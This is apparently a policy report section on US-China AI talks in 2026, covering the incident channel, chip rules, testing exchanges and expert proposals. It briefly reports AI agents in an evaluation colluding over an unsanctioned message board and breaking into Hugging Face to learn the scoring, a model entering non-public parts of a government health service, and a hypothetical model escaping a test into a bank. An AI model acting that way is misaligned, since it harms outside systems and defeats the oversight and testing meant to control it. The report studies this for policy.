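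## Diplomatic channels and the dispute over what they should do

The United States and China could run joint tests only if their governments agreed to them. The two governments began a series of talks on AI in 2026, in which they promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The American side also expects to exchange testing methods. By early December, neither government seemed to have published a method, a test result or a definition of an incident from the talks. American experts disagree about whether the talks should remain an exchange of technical advice or aim for limits on what each country builds.

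### Geneva and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

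The governments then held no AI safety dialogue for two years, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the subject at the AI governance research centre GovAI. Biden and Xi did state a shared position on nuclear weapons during that time. Scientists and former officials kept meeting unofficially, and Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries.

Trump and Xi revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed an agreement to start an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The two sides had not yet agreed on its subject. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese spokesman,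 Guo Jiakun, spoke more broadly of AI serving human progress and the common well-being. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two sides might also discuss youth employment.

### The September agreement

The first round of AI talks was held in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting in a briefing mostly about tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

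Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports this briefly. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

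The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry continued to call the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump limited what the talks could achieve on the day of the announcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he was "not looking to open it up". CAISI estimated the gap at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only four months for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Trump's reason for sharing little therefore rests partly on a lead that his own government's testers have measured as smaller than he claims.

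### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the clearest public statement about testing. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. If officials shared testing practices, it would be their first known exchange on how the two countries test frontier models.

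The Chinese government has not publicly confirmed that part of the agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that Beijing's summary of the September agreement listed neither testing before release nor human authority over decisions. Beijing may have accepted both in private. So far, only the United States has publicly said it expects the two countries to exchange testing methods.

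Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no project.

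Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. They could turn out to be a test that both sides run before release, or only a statement in a communiqué.

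It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that their teams were settling the agenda and the participants, in person and online. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date. The presidents' talks in Shenzhen may have replaced the round, or officials may have met without disclosing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce any result.

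### What would count as an incident

The governments have not said which incidents the new channel covers or what information each side would pass on. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the White House announcement also gave no start date for the channel. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the agreement, shows why these details matter.

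OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the break-in and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

The victim was an American company, but China also had an interest because Chinese developers distribute open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 through Hugging Face. An intruder who could alter the model files could give users around the world a corrupted version of a Chinese model.

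In a second case, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

The governments have not yet chosen a rule for deciding whether either case would call for a warning to Beijing. The table applies three possible rules to the two real cases and to one in which Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, escapes from a test in California and enters a Chinese bank's network.

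| Rule: warn the other government when an AI system... | Hugging Face | Australian health statistics | Heron in the Chinese bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| enters any outside system without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| enters a system in the other country | No known case | No | Yes |
| causes serious damage in the other country | No known damage | No | Only if the bank suffers damage |

The first rule would give both sides early notice of a dangerous pattern of behaviour, but it would also require Washington and Beijing to tell each other about embarrassing failures at their countries' companies. The third rule would be the easiest to accept but the least useful, because the Chinese bank would probably have already discovered any serious damage. The second rule is the most promising place to begin because it covers cases where one government might mistake an accident for an attack.

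### Sending and believing a warning

A government can only warn others about something it knows, and OpenAI's staff would normally learn of an escape before any official did. Under federal practices, developers notify the government voluntarily. California's law allows up to 15 days to report most incidents, but a warning that arrived two weeks after Heron had entered the bank would be of little use. The law also does not require reports to be forwarded to the Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks with China.

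The next difficulty is persuading the other side that the warning is true. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents from American computers would look much like a state operation to officials in Beijing. Washington would call a real accident an accident, but it might also say that about a deliberate attack.

Suppose Beijing believes that 80 of every 100 such intrusions are accidents. Suppose also that Washington sends a warning after every accident, and sends the same message as cover after half of its deliberate attacks. Beijing would then receive 80 true messages and 10 false ones, so a message would raise its estimate of the likelihood of an accident only from 80% to 89%. Silence would have a larger effect, because Beijing would conclude that any intrusion without a message was deliberate. If the company had just been slow to tell Washington about an accident, that conclusion would be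 wrong, and the channel would have made the crisis worse.

Requiring developers to report an escape within hours would reduce this danger, as would an agreement between the governments not to treat the lack of a warning as proof of anything. A warning would also be easier to believe if it contained facts the other side could check. For Heron, these might be the internet addresses the attack came from, when it ran, which systems it reached and when the developer shut it down. The bank could check most of these against its own logs. The American government could leave out the software flaw Heron had used until the bank and others had repaired it, although the bank would want to know about it at once.

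A hotline also requires someone to answer it. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach China's defence minister on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that a hotline for AI could go unused in the same way. No public statement identifies who would staff the new channel or what the receiving government should do after a warning.

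In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche takes the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. LaRoche argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common idea of how to respond. Both are harder to agree on for AI than they were for missiles, because AI agents may belong to a company and act against its wishes, so the government that sends the warning may be unable to promise that the attack has ended.

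### Negotiators and testers

No US or Chinese agency has both the skill to test a frontier model and the authority to negotiate about it. Bessent can speak for the president, and the Treasury helped design the classified cyber benchmarks under the June order. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the NSA decides which models the order covers. He Lifeng outranks the Chinese ministries that write AI rules, but the dangerous-capability tests come from institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which cannot make commitments for the government.

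What happened in Geneva could therefore happen again, perhaps with the roles reversed. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour from before the first round that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven most senior leaders. They advise Washington to match the seniority of any such delegate and to send technical experts from the main agencies. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they quote, says both sides need this mix and would include people with experience of intelligence work and AI laboratories.

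Kimmel suggests seeking some of this knowledge outside the government. After the Beijing summit, the US government asked for public comments on a new board for trade with China. It could do the same for AI, asking questions such as which safety measures will work less well without the other government's involvement. This would take few resources and give companies an early chance to say which test methods they are willing to have officials discuss with Beijing.

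### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Such rules matter to Chinese developers that cannot buy the chips and so rent computing power abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest curbs. The Treasury under Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, had therefore just helped limit China's AI industry.

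China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 1 December its spokesperson called the rules on foreign computing power and advanced semiconductors an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, 蕭 reported in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The spokesperson also complained that the FCC had taken more than 20 measures against China since the two presidents met in Busan in 2025.

American policy on chips is unsettled. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own. Chinese negotiators cannot be sure which policy will be in force by the next round of talks.

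Most of the experts, including MacCarthy, Schonander and Sun, want to keep this dispute out of the safety talks. Sun thinks separate meetings would improve the atmosphere. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the AI dialogue should not cover them. The governments have instead placed the dialogue inside their trade consultations, under the same two officials who negotiate tariffs and minerals.

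One advantage of that arrangement is that trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention. But it also means that a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks, and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027. China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing broke off discussions on military matters, law enforcement and climate change.

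### Copying and containment

The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Critics of Beijing also object to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. These accusations affect testing because a foreign institute that evaluates a closed model sends it thousands of questions and keeps the answers, as does a company that wants to distil it. The American developer sees similar traffic in both cases and has to guess the purpose.

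A promise not to copy would be hard to enforce. In 2015 the two governments agreed that neither would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel considers the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An agreement on testing would avoid some of this problem if it set limits that both sides could observe, such as how many questions an institute may ask and who may see the answers.

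Chinese officials, for their part, suspect that safety talks are a way to hold China back. Chinese state media accused the United States in one article of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a milder complaint to American visitors in Beijing on 13 November, three days before the chip rules. He asked for more dialogue on AI and objected to the habit of turning everything into a security or political matter, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

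This suspicion is most likely to do damage over open-weight models. American testers have good safety reasons to worry about them, but almost all leading Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict them as an indirect way to weaken its industry. The American government would also be asking for restrictions it does not impose itself, since its AI plan of July 2025 encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the two governments discuss how to make such models more secure, a technical problem neither country has solved.

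Trump expressed the same fear from the American side when he said that China wants "to stop our progress." Each government suspects that the other would use a shared limit to catch up or stay ahead. Better tests could reduce the suspicion a little by showing that a limit applies to both countries' models at the same level of ability.

Officials may also use the same words to mean different things. Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American tester might take this to mean a model that obeys its operator, but Kimmel points out that such terms can also refer to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. If the November exchange on testing goes ahead, the officials would do well to start with a specific task and model and leave the general terms for later.

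### Global bodies

Governments signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, in Shanghai in July 2026. It gives Beijing a forum of its own. Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have joined.

The United States is very unlikely to join an international body, given what Trump said in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he rejected "globalist regulation" there. His "joint guardrails" are consistent with this, because he described them as an arrangement for "the two of us". He seems willing to make a bargain with Xi that he would refuse from an international body.

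MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the bilateral talks separate from both the Chinese organisation and an American-led coalition on AI rules, an idea raised at a G7 meeting. They think the talks could one day become what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialist officials from several countries meet often and share their work without making rules. The International Network already works this way. Either China would have to join it, or its members would have to build something new around the US-China dialogue.

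### Could Britain be a bridge?

Britain works more closely with the American testers than any other country does, through the 2024 memorandum and joint assessments such as that of Kimi K3. Its best-known official contact with China on AI is still the 2023 Bletchley summit. Britain's unofficial links with China, such as the IDAIS meetings, are stronger.

AISI depends on the White House for access to American models, which weakens Prime Minister Burnham's offer to act as an "honest broker". American officials might also worry that methods they share with AISI would reach Beijing. Joining the Shanghai organisation would give British officials another place to meet Chinese ones, but it could increase that worry.

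Britain also has no part in the US-China dialogue or its incident channel, although AISI's testing incident in July suggests that it could need such a channel. If a model escaped from a British test into a Chinese network, Britain could not use the new channel to explain directly what had happened. It could ask both governments to let other countries send warnings through the channel, or arrange its own line to Beijing. Either would be more useful in the short term than offering to mediate over capability thresholds, which neither side seems to have asked for.

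Britain's most practical contribution is probably technical. AISI and a Chinese institute could test the same open-weight model on harmless tasks and compare records without needing American permission or exposing any developer's secrets. The results would show whether British and Chinese testers can reproduce each other's scores, though not whether the US government would accept a Chinese score.

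### Exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which neither side gives anything up. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and explain how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would also share ways of reducing those dangers, such as keeping a model inside a safe environment, but each government would decide for itself what to do.

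The word "parallel" here comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In parallel action, neither side's testing or restraint depends on what the other does. For example, the American government would examine Heron before release to learn what Heron could do, whether or not China examined Kimi.

A major advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on trust. Measures that each government adopted for its own sake would continue through a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan. If each had instead promised to delay dangerous models on condition that the other did too, a suspicion of cheating would give both a reason to stop delaying them. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the nuclear understanding of 2024 as a model. In their account, Biden and Xi each already intended to follow the principle and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

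But nuclear command was an easy case, because neither government had much to gain from letting a machine launch missiles. Delaying a frontier model costs a company money and may mean its country loses its lead. Parallel action works when a government would take the step anyway, but it does little when a government would hold back a dangerous model only if its rival did the same, which is the situation that makes people fear a race.

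Exchanging methods could also reveal elicitation techniques. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive. For testing, this might mean how many attempts each side allows a model, how it grades answers and how it checks transcripts for cheating.

### Red lines and constraints

Triolo expects more from the talks, though not arms control. He thinks the governments could build a crisis-management mechanism and define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, part of what Triolo had proposed, but they have not defined the red lines that would determine when to use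 it.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. MacCarthy and Schonander would also like each side to promise to contact the other between meetings when something urgent happens. They accept that red lines and limits on release might follow once the governments have rebuilt some trust. Triolo would presumably answer that another incident like the Hugging Face one may happen before then.

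McGuire goes furthest of the four. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants safety agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI somewhat and mildly limit American models too. Only his position deals directly with the race, since a government could slow down knowing that its rival had promised to do the same. McGuire also thinks the United States can tighten chip controls and still cooperate on safety.

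Beijing would find that combination hard to accept, because it would be agreeing to limit its models while Washington forcibly limited China's hardware. Constraints on models also depend on measuring what the models can do. If the two governments agreed to bar companies from releasing any model with Heron's abilities, they could not yet jointly determine which models have them.

Kimmel is sceptical of even larger plans, such as a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. China is building up its nuclear forces towards parity rather than negotiating while it is behind. Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way, since a government that thinks it is behind has little reason to freeze the gap.

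### What former negotiators think is possible

Kimmel surveyed people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and people who work on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress and then for how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks.

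Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former negotiators were much more pessimistic about achieving it. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of cooperation, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Its members know more about AI safety, but they may also be inclined to believe in the kind of talks they organise. The negotiators have seen official talks fail, though mostly on other subjects.

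Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel proposes a working group on one or two narrow subjects, which would begin with exchanges of information that take little effort and move on to technical cooperation if those went well.

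Choosing biology makes political sense because neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen. But it is a hard place to start comparing tests, since even Britain and the United States have published no comparable results. Cyber tests are further advanced and easier to score. However, each government's spies break into the other's networks, and neither government would welcome a precise common measure of how well AI can do this.

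Repairing open-source software avoids part of this conflict, since Chinese and American companies use much of the same code and both benefit when someone fixes it. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but that the work itself would need close cooperation. A government that found a serious flaw would have to report it for repair and give up the chance to exploit it. Reporting such flaws would be a harder test of the dialogue for either government than exchanging documents on how to evaluate models.
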